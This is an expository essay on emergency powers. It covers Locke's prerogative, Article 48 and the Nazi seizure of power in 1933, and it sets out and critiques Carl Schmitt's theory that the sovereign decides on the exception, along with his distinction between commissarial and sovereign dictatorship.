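# Sovereignty as the Decision on the Exception: Carl Schmitt, Giorgio Agamben and Their Liberal Critics

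## Emergency powers and the Weimar background

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use in war, insurrection, epidemic or some other grave danger, but not in ordinary times. Most constitutions provide for them, but legislators cannot foresee every danger, and some dangers move faster than a legislature can. Someone then has to act before the law can be changed. Constitutional theorists have long disagreed about who that should be and whether the law can still bind them. The most notorious answer came from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, a danger so extreme that the state suspends its own legal order, in whole or in part, to survive it. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben later built on this definition, and many liberal lawyers have tried to refute it.

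### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke addressed this problem more than two centuries before Schmitt, in a chapter of his *Two Treatises of Government*, a founding text of liberalism. In that chapter, included in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, he argues that legislators cannot foresee everything, that a legislature is large, slow and often out of session, and that even a good law can do harm if officials apply it rigidly. For example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but pulling it down may be the only way to stop a fire next door from spreading. The executive therefore needs what Locke calls prerogative, a power to serve the public good as the ruler thinks best, "without the prescription of the law and sometimes even against it".

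Locke's prerogative allows the executive to break the law as well as fill gaps in it. Its purpose distinguishes it from arbitrary rule. The people entrust the power to the ruler for their own good, and a ruler who uses it for private ends is no longer exercising prerogative. The people may then set limits on the power by statute. Locke denies that this encroaches on the ruler, because the ruler never had a right to harm them.

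Locke also noticed that honest use of the power is risky. A good prince breaks the letter of the law for everyone's benefit, and nobody complains. A worse successor then cites those acts as a right of the office. Locke repeats with approval an old saying that the reigns of good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties.

Locke says there is "no judge on earth" to decide whether a ruler has used prerogative well when the legislature can meet only if the executive calls it. The people can only "appeal to Heaven", by which he means resistance, by force if necessary. He did not expect this to cause constant disorder, since people rise only when a majority feels the wrong and is weary of it. The safeguard is thin, because Locke supplies a standard, the public good, but no institution to apply it, which leaves only revolt. Even so, a ruler who ignores the standard has done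 wrong, whether or not any court can rule on it.

### States of emergency and liberal constitutionalism

Much of modern emergency law is an attempt to supply the institution that Locke left out. A state of emergency is a legal status. A constitution or statute specifies who may declare it, on what grounds, which extra powers follow, how long they last and who can end them. The powers might include curfews, bans on assembly, detention without the usual procedure, the requisition of property, or government by decree. Under Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958, for instance, the president may take emergency measures in a grave crisis, but must first consult the prime minister and the presidents of both chambers, and may not dissolve the National Assembly while using the power. The drafters had in mind the German experience described below.

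Rules of this kind belong to liberal constitutionalism, the doctrine that public power is legitimate only when officials hold it under law, exercise it within legal limits and respect individual rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, liberal constitutionalists typically hold that every legitimate act of state must apply a general legal norm, so that people answer to predictable rules rather than to the will of particular persons. Emergencies put great strain on this belief, especially in Germany under the Weimar constitution.

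### Article 48

The Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, takes its name from the town where an elected assembly wrote its constitution. The drafters gave the central role to the parliament, the Reichstag, but they also created a president with a seven-year term and considerable powers. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* calls the office a kind of "substitute emperor". Article 48 contained the most important of the president's powers.

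The first paragraph of Article 48 allowed the president to use the army against any federal state that failed in its duties to the Reich, the national state. The second, broader paragraph allowed the president to take the measures necessary to restore public security and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered, using armed force if needed. To do so, the president could temporarily suspend, in whole or in part, seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. The text did not expressly allow the president to make laws, but in practice the word "measures" was soon interpreted to include that power.

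The president's emergency powers were subject to checks. The chancellor or the responsible minister had to countersign, and the president had to inform the Reichstag at once, which could cancel any measure by a simple majority. A statute was supposed to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. The serious weakness was Article 25, which let the president dissolve the Reichstag and call new elections within sixty days. He could use this power when he expected parliament to cancel a decree, or when it had just done so.

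Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was the republic's first president, used Article 48 heavily. Morsey's document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) counts 136 emergency decrees from 1919 to 1923; other accounts give the same figure for Ebert's use of the article, without those dates. At first he used it mostly against uprisings, and by October 1922 he was using it against speculation in foreign currency, which stretched the idea of public order a good deal. But he acted in agreement with the government and parliament. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone, and adds that he gave the powers back after a short period each time.

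Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal who distrusted democracy and became president in 1925, used Article 48 for a different purpose. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected a finance bill from Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority, and Hindenburg put the bill into force by decree. On 18 July the deputies cancelled the decree by 236 votes to 221, as the constitution allowed, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day. The September election strengthened the Nazis and the Communists, which made a majority even harder to find, and from then on decrees took the place of legislation.

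| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

In July 1932 the Reich government used Article 48 to take over Prussia, the largest of the states, which led to a court case. That September, 512 of the 560 deputies who voted backed a Communist motion against Chancellor Franz von Papen. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*, the vote had no legal effect because Hermann Göring, the Nazi presiding over the session, had ignored an order dissolving the Reichstag. The dissolution stood, and Papen's government stayed in office.

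Article 48's role in the republic's collapse is less clear than it appears from the table. A parliament in which no majority will govern has already stopped doing its job, and someone still had to pass a budget. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum stops short of calling the article the sole cause. The Deutsches Historisches Museum, however, argues that the parties never had to reach agreement because decrees were always available. On this account, the emergency power helped cause the paralysis that then justified its use.

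### February and March 1933

Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition of Nazis and conservative nationalists. The cabinet minutes in Morsey record that the next day Papen, now vice-chancellor, proposed that the coming election should be the last, and Hitler gave a binding promise that it would be.

On the night of 27 February the Reichstag building burned. The government blamed a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, citing Article 48. The decree suspended all seven rights listed in the article "until further notice", although the constitution allowed them to be suspended only temporarily. It also allowed the Reich government to take over the powers of state governments that failed to restore order, and it introduced the death penalty for several crimes, including arson. The Reichstag could have cancelled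 the decree, but it was not sitting because an election campaign was under way. Morsey calls the decree the real constitution of the Third Reich, since the emergency it began never ended.

The election of 5 March gave the Nazis 43.9 per cent of the vote and 288 of 647 seats. With their nationalist allies they had a majority, but not the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. They wanted to do this through an enabling act, a law by which parliament hands its power to legislate to the government. Such acts were familiar. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists eleven between 1914 and 1927. Each was limited in time and subject, and most dealt with war, inflation or trade. Hitler's government used these precedents to make its own act look respectable, and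 took part of the title, "the distress of people and Reich", from an act of December 1923.

On 15 March, Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick explained to the cabinet what a constitutional amendment required. Two-thirds of the members had to attend, and two-thirds of those voting had to be in favour. That meant 432 deputies had to attend if the 81 Communists counted as members, but only 378 if they did not. The government had already begun arresting the Communists and kept all of them out. It also had the rules changed so that deputies absent without excuse would count as present, though it did not need this change. On 23 March, 94 of the 120 Social Democrats attended and voted against the bill; the rest were in custody or in flight. All the other deputies present voted for it, and it passed by 444 to 94.

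Those 444 votes would have been a two-thirds majority even if every deputy had attended. The government could not have reached that number without the 72 deputies of the Catholic Centre Party. Hitler had won them over with assurances that he promised to confirm in a letter, which never came. Brüning had argued within the party that the whole course rested on a breach of law in substance if not in form, but he voted with his colleagues. The five deputies of the liberal State Party said afterwards that they had voted yes to keep the Reich's leadership from abandoning legality altogether.

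Under the Enabling Act of 1933, the cabinet could make laws without parliament, and these laws could depart from the constitution as long as they preserved the Reichstag and the upper house as institutions and the president's rights. The act was to lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different government took office. Hitler's regime extended it in 1937, 1939 and 1943. The Allies repealed it after the war, but no one ever formally abolished the Weimar constitution.

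### Carl Schmitt

Schmitt was born in 1888 to a Catholic family of modest means in Plettenberg, a small town in Westphalia. He served in the military administration during the First World War, where he saw firsthand how a state works under emergency conditions, and then taught constitutional law in Bonn and later Berlin. His main books closely followed the republic's crises. *Dictatorship* (1921) is a history of emergency rule. *Political Theology* (1922) sets out his theory of sovereignty, and *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy* (1923) attacks the legitimacy of parliamentary government. *The Concept of the Political* (1927) traces all politics to the distinction between friend and enemy. *Constitutional Theory* (1928) is his most systematic work. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) he argued that the president, not a court, should protect the constitution, and in *Legality and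 Legitimacy* (1932) he analysed the breakdown of parliamentary rule.

Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933. Within weeks of the Enabling Act, in a commentary that Morsey reprints, he welcomed it as a turning point in constitutional history and an expression of the victory of the "national revolution". He pointed out, correctly, that the act had no limits on its content and so differed in kind from earlier enabling acts, but he did not treat this as an objection. He warned his fellow lawyers against using the sophistry of the old party state to undermine the legal foundations of the new state. In May he joined the Nazi party, and he quickly rose to a leading position in the legal profession.

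In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the leaders of the SA, his party's paramilitary force, shot without trial, along with other opponents. Schmitt defended the killings in an essay, "The Führer Protects the Law", writing that Hitler's deed "was genuine jurisdiction". Pandolfini quotes this passage in *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)*, together with Schmitt's claim that the leader unites the highest sovereign and judicial authority in his person. Schmitt also helped drive Jewish scholars out of German law. His influence ended in 1936, when an SS newspaper attacked him as an opportunist who had come late to the movement, though he kept his professorship until the end of the war. The Allies detained and questioned him but did not try him. He never returned to university teaching and never recanted, and he kept writing until shortly before his death in 1985.

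Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's Weimar theory can be separated from his Nazism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Joseph Bendersky, George Schwab and Ellen Kennedy among those who think it can. They read his books of the 1920s as an acute study of what a liberal constitution needs to function, and Bendersky and Schwab attribute his conversion in 1933 to ambition rather than any deep sympathy for Nazi ideas. Richard Wolin, David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman see continuity instead. Dyzenhaus and Scheuerman argue that Schmitt's hostility to liberal law, like his antisemitism, disposed him to support the regime. Pandolfini also sees continuity, arguing that a theory which demands a homogeneous people invites violence against those who do not fit. Even Schmitt's professed defence of the Weimar constitution in its last years is at times hard to distinguish from a call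 for a more authoritarian one.

Opportunism may well explain why Schmitt joined the Nazi Party, but it doesn't explain as well why his ideas needed so little alteration when he did. He announced at the time that he had given up decisionism, the view that a legal order ultimately rests on someone's decision and not on a norm, yet his 1934 essay still finds the law in what one man decided to do. None of this refutes his earlier books, since an argument can be sound whoever makes it, and Locke had already argued that no legislature can foresee every danger. Schmitt's record is stronger evidence against the idea that the person who decides in an emergency stands above all law. His theory gave him no legal ground for calling the killings of 1934 murder, whereas Locke would have called them a breach of trust.

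## Schmitt's argument that the sovereign decides on the exception

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Earlier jurists had usually defined sovereignty as the highest power in a state, one that derives from no other. Schmitt thought it mattered little whether this was right, because nobody disputes it and it settles nothing. People fight over who decides what public safety or the public interest requires when they disagree about it. He therefore looked for the sovereign in moments of extreme danger, when somebody has to make that decision. He meant his definition as a general theory of the state.

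### What the definition covers

Schmitt defines the sovereign in the sentence "Souverän ist, wer über den Ausnahmezustand entscheidet". This can mean that the sovereign decides what counts as an exception or what to do about one. The political theorist Tracy Strong, in a foreword to the English translation, argues that Schmitt meant both and that neither makes sense without the other. Schmitt confirms that he meant both two pages after the definition, where he says that the sovereign decides whether there is an extreme emergency and how to end it.

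A constitution can separate these two decisions, or let one body overrule another on both, as Article 48 let the Reichstag overrule the president. Schmitt saw such divisions as a liberal attempt to repress the question of sovereignty. He thought that without the Reichstag's check, Article 48 would give the president the same kind of power that had made the French king sovereign after the monarchy's restoration.

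Schmitt credited the core of his idea to Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist. Bodin had asked whether a prince's promises to the estates, the assemblies that represented the main orders of society, ended his sovereignty. He answered that the promises bind the prince in ordinary times but not in urgent necessity. If the prince had to consult the estates first, they could act without him. But the estates were not masters of the law either, so he would also have to be able to act without them. Sovereignty would then pass back and forth between them, which Bodin thought absurd. He concluded that sovereignty was indivisible and that its real mark was the authority to suspend valid law.

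Schmitt also claimed that Locke's doctrine had no room for the exception. This claim is odd because Locke wrote a chapter on prerogative, and Strong remarks that one would have expected Schmitt to mention it.

### The argument step by step

Schmitt does not number his steps. The first two below come from his second chapter and the rest from his first.

1. No rule applies itself. A rule is general and a case is particular, so someone has to decide that the case falls under the rule, and this decision adds something that nobody could have deduced from the rule alone.
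2. No rule names its own interpreter. The content of a rule tells people how to decide a case, but not who should decide it. Unless someone has the final say, anyone can claim to be applying the rule correctly.
3. Rules presuppose a normal situation. They work only where everyday life is regular enough for people to follow them. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos."
4. Someone has to decide whether the situation is normal. The rules cannot settle this, because whether they apply depends on the answer.
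5. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, or every measure that an emergency might require.
6. A constitution can therefore do no more than indicate who may act.
7. If that person acts without checks, and decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, that person is the sovereign.
8. The sovereign's decision suspends the law while the state survives. The decision "frees itself from all normative ties", and this shows that the legal order "rests on a decision and not on a norm".

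A hypothetical constitution allows the president to declare an emergency on three grounds: invasion, insurrection and natural disaster. The president may then call out the army, impose a curfew and requisition buildings. One Friday the computers that settle payments between banks fail, and the engineers cannot repair them. Wages do not arrive and bank cards stop working. By Sunday lorry drivers cannot buy the fuel they need to take food to the cities.

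Some ministers suspect foreign sabotage and call it an invasion, but the attorney general replies that an invasion requires soldiers. The meaning of "invasion" does not settle this dispute (step 1) or show who should settle it (step 2). Another clause of the constitution might assign the question to a court, however, and Schmitt's legal critics emphasize such norms of competence, the rules on who may decide a matter and by what procedure.

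Under ordinary contract law, anyone who fails to pay on Monday is in default. That law presupposes that people can pay (step 3). If the courts enforced it now, they would bankrupt a large part of the country for no good reason. The president thinks that normal conditions have ended, while the opposition thinks the engineers need two more days. Contract law provides no basis for choosing between them (step 4).

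The listed powers don't help either, because a curfew doesn't get food to people. The president needs to postpone debts, ration fuel and make shops accept paper vouchers, none of which the drafters foresaw (step 5). They could add payment failures to the list afterwards, but the next danger would probably be different. Only a clause that let the president do whatever was necessary in any grave danger would have been sure to cover this case (step 6). The president issues the decrees anyway, without the legal power to do so, and the banks and the police obey. By Schmitt's definition, the president is the sovereign (step 7), and contract law had always depended on the president's willingness to leave it in force (step 8).

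### From the weak claim to the strong claim

Schmitt's argument contains a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that law cannot list every emergency or every measure needed, so it must leave someone discretion. The strong claim is that the decision on the exception is free of all legal limits and is the foundation of law. Steps 1 to 6 support the weak claim well, as the payment failure shows. The strong claim appears only in steps 7 and 8, and the earlier steps do not establish it.

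Schmitt says that nobody can anticipate the details of an emergency or spell out what it may require. From this he concludes, in a single sentence, that the power to deal with it "must necessarily be unlimited" in both its conditions and its content. But the drafters of a constitution can limit a power without foreseeing what emergencies will arise or how anyone will use it. They could allow the president to do whatever is necessary in any grave danger, but require that decrees lapse after thirty days unless parliament renews them, that elections go ahead, and that nobody be executed without trial.

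Schmitt mentions such devices, including mutual control, time limits and lists of permitted powers. He grants that they make the question of sovereignty less significant but denies that they remove it. He seems to think that a case could always arise in which keeping a limit would destroy the state, and someone would then have to decide whether to keep it. That is true, and it means that an official may one day have to choose between the law and the survival of the state, as Locke also believed. But it does not follow that an official who chooses survival has broken no law.

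Part of the difficulty is that Schmitt uses the word "exception" in two senses. In one passage it is a case of extreme peril, a danger to the state's existence. A few pages later he says that an emergency decree need not amount to an exception, and that the mark of a real one is "principally unlimited authority", the suspension of the entire existing order. In the first sense, whether the person who deals with the exception has unlimited authority is an open question. In the second, that person is free of legal limits by definition, and the open question is whether any danger ever requires such authority. The payment failure is certainly a grave danger, but a president who postpones debts and leaves the courts, the criminal law and the election calendar alone has not suspended the entire order.

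The same problem affects step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt thinks that if officials keep applying the law as usual in a completely abnormal situation, the results will be haphazard and hinder efforts to end the emergency. In the example, this is true of the law on debts but not of the law on murder. Chaos is rarely so complete that no rule applies, so the need for a normal situation usually justifies suspending particular laws, not the whole legal order.

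The Greek philosopher Panagiotis Kondylis goes further, arguing in *Jurisprudence, State of Emergency (Exception) and Decision* (1995) that there are only two possibilities. A constitution may provide for its own suspension, and if officials follow that provision, the legal order survives even while much of it is suspended. Or the legal order may collapse completely, in which case the authority to decide on the exception collapses with it and lawyers have nothing more to say. Schmitt wanted a situation in between, in which law recedes but the state remains, along with an order that is still in some sense juristic. Kondylis cannot see how an order that is not a legal order could still be a matter for jurists.

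This is a serious objection to step 8, where Schmitt treats the decision as both free of law and legally significant. His best reply would be that the sovereign's authority never came from the legal order, but then he has to explain where it came from.

### Is sovereignty a fact or a right?

Schmitt's argument requires a sovereign who is both able to suspend the law and be obeyed, and entitled to do so. He denied that force alone creates authority, citing Rousseau's remark that a robber's pistol is also a power, and he called the connection between actual power and the highest legal power the fundamental problem of sovereignty. He also said that jurists should define the state's sovereignty as a monopoly on deciding rather than on coercion.

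Schmitt's way of identifying the sovereign appears to be factual. In *Kierkegaard and Schmitt on the State of Exception*, the legal scholar Joshua Neoh (2024) reads him as saying that we know who the sovereign is once we know whose decision can in fact suspend the law. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, too, Schmitt holds that a sovereign needs no recognition in the constitution. A constitution can specify who ought to decide, but as Kondylis points out, it cannot guarantee that a "strong man" will not decide instead, or that a revolutionary movement will not emerge from the crisis in power. Nobody can be sure who the sovereign is until the crisis is over, which is one reason critics say that the definition cannot be tested.

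A factual test also gives awkward results in peaceful countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that in many Western democracies probably nobody could successfully suspend the whole legal order. Those countries may be badly prepared for a radical emergency, but they plainly have law, so a legal order can exist without a sovereign of Schmitt's kind. The encyclopedia concludes that he must mean that a legal order loses its legitimacy once no sovereign guarantees the normal conditions it depends on. This claim avoids the counterexample, but the eight steps do not prove it. They show at most that somebody may need to decide, which does not make the decision rightful.

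Even the sovereign's de facto power has limits. The sovereign needs others to carry out orders and, according to the encyclopedia, can act effectively only with the support of a large or powerful enough part of society. In the example, the banks and the police obeyed because postponing debts seemed sensible to them. They might have refused if the president had used the payment failure to cancel an election. The president could then have suspended one law but not another, which is far less than the absolute power in step 8.

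### Decisionism and Hobbes

Schmitt coined the word "decisionist" for thinkers who rest the legal order on a decision. His model was Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who wrote *Leviathan*. Schmitt took the Latin maxim *autoritas, non veritas facit legem*, "authority, not truth, makes the law", from him. On this view, a rule becomes law because someone with authority has enacted it, and a wise rule that nobody has enacted is not law.

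Hobbes also gave Schmitt an argument against the idea that laws can rule in place of people. Some of Hobbes's opponents held that the state's power should be subordinate to spiritual power because spiritual power was of a higher order. Hobbes replied that only people can obey, so this would mean that whoever held the state's power must obey whoever held spiritual power. The saddler's art serves the rider's, he said, but that does not mean every saddler must obey every rider. Schmitt used this argument against Hugo Krabbe, a Dutch jurist who had written that modern people live under the rule of laws and no longer under the authority of persons. Schmitt objected that Krabbe ignored the person who decides what the laws require.

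Everyday law also involves decisions of this kind. When a final court misreads a statute, its judgment still binds the parties, so the judgment's force cannot come from being correct. Schmitt wrote, "Looked at normatively, the decision emanates from nothingness." He meant that although judges have reasons for their rulings, the rule they apply does not supply everything that makes a ruling binding. This extra element is very small in normal times, when rules guide most of the result, but in the exception the rules no longer apply and only the decision is left.

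This is a good account of judging, but it gives little support to the attack on liberalism. As Kondylis notes, the gap between a rule and its application is as old as law and exists under every kind of regime. A judge who fills a small gap is still working under the rule, and Schmitt needs a separate argument to get from that judge to someone who works under no rule at all.

In his last chapter Schmitt discusses Joseph de Maistre, a Catholic opponent of the French Revolution, who held that on the most essential questions, making a decision without delay or appeal matters more than what is decided. This is often true of a rationing plan, where a mediocre scheme today is better than an excellent one next month, but it is plainly false of a decision about whom to shoot. Schmitt himself seems to have wanted some standard, since he wrote in the preface to the second edition, dated November 1933,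 that the decisionist carries out "the good law of the correctly recognized political situation". A situation that can be correctly recognised can also be misread, but Schmitt offers no way to tell which has happened and gives nobody the authority to judge.

### The miracle and the rule

The book's title refers to Schmitt's thesis that the main concepts of the modern theory of the state are theological concepts in secular form. For example, the all-powerful God became the all-powerful lawgiver. The most important analogy for sovereignty is that "the exception in jurisprudence is analogous to the miracle in theology." The sovereign sets aside the laws of the state in the exception, as God sets aside the laws of nature in a miracle.

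Schmitt used the comparison to explain why liberals dislike the exception. He thought the constitutional state had triumphed together with deism, the belief that God made the world and its laws and does not intervene in it. Deists rejected miracles, and liberal jurists wanted a legal order in which nobody intervenes from above. His main example was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who identified the state with its legal order and whose theory, as Neoh puts it, has laws but no sovereign.

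Neoh explains the purpose of the analogy by distinguishing between breaking a norm and suspending it. In the Bible, God commands Abraham to kill his son Isaac. If Abraham had acted on his own, he would have broken the rule against murder, but God can suspend that rule. Similarly, an ordinary person who acts against the law is a criminal, whereas the sovereign suspends the law. But believers accept that God may suspend a moral rule because they hold that he made the moral law and stands above it. Schmitt has to prove that a human being can stand above the law of a state, and the comparison assumes it.

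Kondylis also argues that Schmitt's analogy between the exception and the miracle, if it holds, counts against Schmitt's hope of a legal theory of the exception. Theology cannot explain miracles because believers, though they expect them, cannot say how, when or where they will happen. Jurists likewise can say that an exception may come, but they cannot describe it in advance or bring it under a legal concept.

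Schmitt also believed that we can learn more from the exception than from normal life. "The rule proves nothing; the exception proves everything," he wrote. When the law runs smoothly, people follow it out of routine and don't notice that it depends on conditions someone has to secure. Strong gives the example of an exchange programme director who lets a student go to France although the student's grades are too low. By calling this an exception, the director confirms the rule, but also shows that people made the rule and that it does not control them automatically.

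There is some truth in this, since a crisis does show whom people will obey under pressure, but it is weaker evidence of why they obey the rest of the time. A shipwreck reveals who takes charge of the lifeboats, but the crew may have followed orders in calm weather more out of habit, for wages or from respect. Kondylis adds that Schmitt never developed the legal theory that readers might expect from his remark. Even his *Constitutional Theory* treats the exception only in passing. Kondylis doubts that there was much to develop, because such a theory could add little to the point that the existing legal order might be suspended at any moment.

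To support his preference for the exception, Schmitt quotes the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whom he calls a "Protestant theologian", as writing that the exception explains both itself and the general case. Neoh offers two readings of the quotation. In the first, Schmitt's sovereign is the political version of Kierkegaard's exception. In the second, Kierkegaard's exceptional figure is the martyr, who defies the state and accepts death at its hands, so Schmitt is wrong to use the quotation in support of the sovereign. Neoh leaves the choice to the reader. On either reading, a person can find extreme cases revealing without admiring whoever gives the orders in them.

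### Whose normality?

Schmitt did not regard "normal" in steps 3 and 4 as a neutral description. He observed that every party to a conflict says it wants the general good, and that public order looks very different depending on who decides when it has been disturbed. His examples were a militaristic bureaucracy, a self-governing body with a commercial spirit and a radical party organisation. A general strike might look like the collapse of order to the bureaucracy and the beginning of a better order to the radical party.

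The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the need for a sovereign decision is greatest in a divided society, where the sovereign has to take one group's side about what is normal and may have to impose that view on the others by force. Schmitt later made this explicit in *The Concept of the Political* with his distinction between friend and enemy. An enemy in his sense is a group that one's own group might have to fight in a war, regardless of personal dislike. Differences of religion, class or nationality become political when they are strong enough to divide people into groups that are prepared to kill each other.

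Schmitt applied the distinction between friend and enemy within the state as well as between states. In a passage quoted in George Schwab's introduction to his translation of *Political Theology*, Schmitt repeats that legal norms presuppose a normal situation, and says that the need for internal peace compels the state in critical situations "to decide also upon the domestic enemy". Whoever declares an exception therefore also says who threatens normal life. In the payment crisis, the president might blame hoarders, foreign-owned banks or the engineers' union, and the police would then restore a different normality in each case.

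Step 3 does not justify this much. It requires only that life be regular enough for courts and markets to work, and people who disagree deeply can share that regularity. Catholics and Social Democrats in the Weimar Republic wanted very different societies, but the same courts enforced their contracts. Schmitt asked for more when he wrote that norms need a "homogeneous medium", since homogeneity can easily come to mean agreement about what sort of society people should live in.

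## Two kinds of dictatorship

The sovereign of *Political Theology* answers to nobody, but a year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921; English edition 2014), Schmitt had written about emergency rulers who do have someone above them. He defines a dictator there as a person or body that exercises state power free of legal restrictions to end an abnormal situation. The dictator breaks the law to restore conditions in which law can work, so he should aim to make himself unnecessary. Schmitt called a dictatorship that does not aim at a definite result "an arbitrary despotism". Docupedia's *Dictatorship* notes that the word has since lost this meaning and become a label for illegitimate rule by force.

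Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictatorship. In a commissarial dictatorship, someone else appoints the dictator for a specific task and a limited time, to save an existing constitution. In a sovereign dictatorship, the dictator claims constituent power, the people's power to give themselves a constitution, in order to make a new one.

### From Rome to the French Convention

In the Roman Republic, a consul, at the Senate's request, appointed a dictator for at most six months to win a war or put down a revolt. No other magistrate could veto his orders and nobody could appeal his sentences, but by custom he stepped down as soon as he had finished the job.

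Jean Bodin, from whom Schmitt took the core of his idea of sovereignty, denied that the Roman dictator was sovereign, because his power was borrowed, and compared him to a commissar. An ordinary official holds a permanent post under a law that fixes his duties, and the king cannot simply take the post back. A commissar carries out one piece of business on the king's instructions, and the king can recall him at any time. He depends completely on the king, but he may have more power over everyone else than an official does, because no statute fixes what he may do. Schmitt thought that kings had established absolute monarchy partly through such agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither the king nor the commissar was yet a sovereign dictator. The commissar could not decide on the exception, while the king decided by his own authority and normally governed through law.

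The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius disagreed with Bodin. He argued that if nobody can dismiss a dictator during his term, the dictator has supreme power for that term, however long it is. Hobbes proposed to settle the matter by asking whether the people can assemble without the ruler's consent while he holds power. If they can, he is only their first servant, and if they cannot, they have made him a monarch. This is a better criterion than the length of the term, because a deadline does little to limit a dictator who can ignore it.

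Emmanuel Sieyès, the leading constitutional thinker of the French Revolution, distinguished constituent power from constituted powers such as parliaments and courts, which exist under a constitution and cannot alter its foundations. The nation's constituent power creates the constitution, so no constitution can bind it. After Sieyès, a revolutionary could claim a commission from the people. Oliver Cromwell had overthrown England's existing order in 1653, but he said that his power came from God, so Schmitt classed him as a sovereign and not as a sovereign dictator.

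Such a commission differs from a king's because a people, according to Sieyès, has no definite will until its representatives give it one. A king can tell his commissar what he wants and dismiss him for doing something else. The people's representatives depend entirely on the people in theory, but in practice they tell the people what it wants. Schmitt saw this oddity and described a dictator "who also dictates to his superior".

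His main example is the National Convention, which met in September 1792 to write a constitution for France. It finished the constitution in June 1793, and once the voters had accepted it, the Convention's mandate was over. In October, with France at war and counter-revolutionaries active at home, the Convention declared the government "revolutionary" until peace came and suspended the new constitution, which never took effect. Neither the constitution nor the Convention's mandate authorised this, so the deputies appealed directly to the people's constituent power, which they said the war and the counter-revolution were preventing the people from using.

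The Convention combined dictatorship with sovereignty. It decided on the exception, as a king had done, but claimed to do so as the agent of the people it was ruling by force. Bertrand Barère, one of its deputies, had already defended this arrangement in April 1793 by arguing that the people were exercising dictatorship over themselves. Even the Committee of Public Safety, which Robespierre came to dominate, was legally only the Convention's agent, and the Convention overthrew him in July 1794.

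### Five questions that tell them apart

| Question | Commissarial dictatorship | Sovereign dictatorship | The Convention, from October 1793 | Germany, from February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A body that already has the legal power to do so | Nobody with such a power | The Convention prolonged its own rule | The president appointed Hitler; the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act |
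| For what purpose? | To save the existing constitution | To make a new one possible | To defeat the enemies of the revolution and its constitution | Officially, to restore order and relieve "the distress of people and Reich" |
| Who ends it? | The appointing body, unless the task or term ends first | The dictator, once the new constitution is in force | The Convention | On paper, a deadline of 1937; in practice, nobody in Germany |
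| May the constitution be changed? | No, only suspended or breached for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the Enabling Act |
| Whose authority does the dictator claim? | The constitution's | The people's | The people's | The constitution's, and that of a "national revolution" |

The Convention is hard to classify by its purpose, because it suspended a constitution that voters had just approved, supposedly to protect it. Schmitt attributes much the same argument to Abraham Lincoln and treats it as the typical justification of a commissarial dictatorship. He nevertheless counts the Convention as a sovereign dictatorship, because no existing body had the power to authorise the suspension. His classification therefore depends more on the source of authority than on the declared purpose. This is sensible, since almost anyone who seizes power can claim to be protecting something.

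Germany in 1933 is harder to classify. The Reichstag Fire Decree was commissarial in form, since it rested on Article 48 and suspended only rights listed there. The Enabling Act, however, let the cabinet depart from the constitution by statute, which no commissarial dictator may do. The government said that the constitution allowed this, but Schmitt had written in his 1921 book that the Reichstag, as a constituted power, could not give the president an unlimited commission. If he was right, it is hard to see how the Reichstag could give one to the cabinet.

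But Hitler's government doesn't fit the second type well either. A sovereign dictatorship is supposed to be a transition that ends when a new constitution takes effect, and Hitler never produced a new constitution. His rule began with the forms of a commissarial dictatorship and acquired the powers of a sovereign one. By the standard of *Dictatorship*, it then became a plain despotism because it had no goal whose achievement would end it. Schmitt did not apply that standard when he welcomed the Enabling Act.

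### The 1924 essay on Article 48

In April 1924 Schmitt gave a lecture on the president's emergency powers to a conference of German constitutional lawyers in Jena, and later added it to the second edition of *Dictatorship*. Most lawyers then believed that because Article 48 listed seven rights the president could suspend, he had to leave every other article of the constitution alone. Schmitt argued that Article 48 gave the president two separate powers. He could suspend the seven rights, and he could take any measures necessary to restore order, even if they breached other articles. In his view, such a breach made an exception in a particular situation but left the breached article in force.

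Schmitt had good evidence for this. Speakers in the assembly that wrote the constitution had described two powers, and governments had acted on that reading. In 1923 a commissioner of the Reich dismissed the ministers of Saxony, and a general forbade the state's parliament to meet. Special criminal courts had operated under Article 48, although the constitution's ban on extraordinary courts was not on the list. Much of this was illegal on the majority's view, and Schmitt thought no effective emergency government could stay within the list.

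Schmitt therefore held that the president could set up such courts, remove state governments and civil servants, interfere with business, and issue decrees that bound citizens much as statutes did. He set no fixed limit on the physical force the president could use. A justice minister had told the assembly that the president could use poison gas against cities if necessary, and Schmitt had agreed in 1921. He found it absurd that the drafters had carefully listed freedom of the press but had not mentioned the power over life and death.

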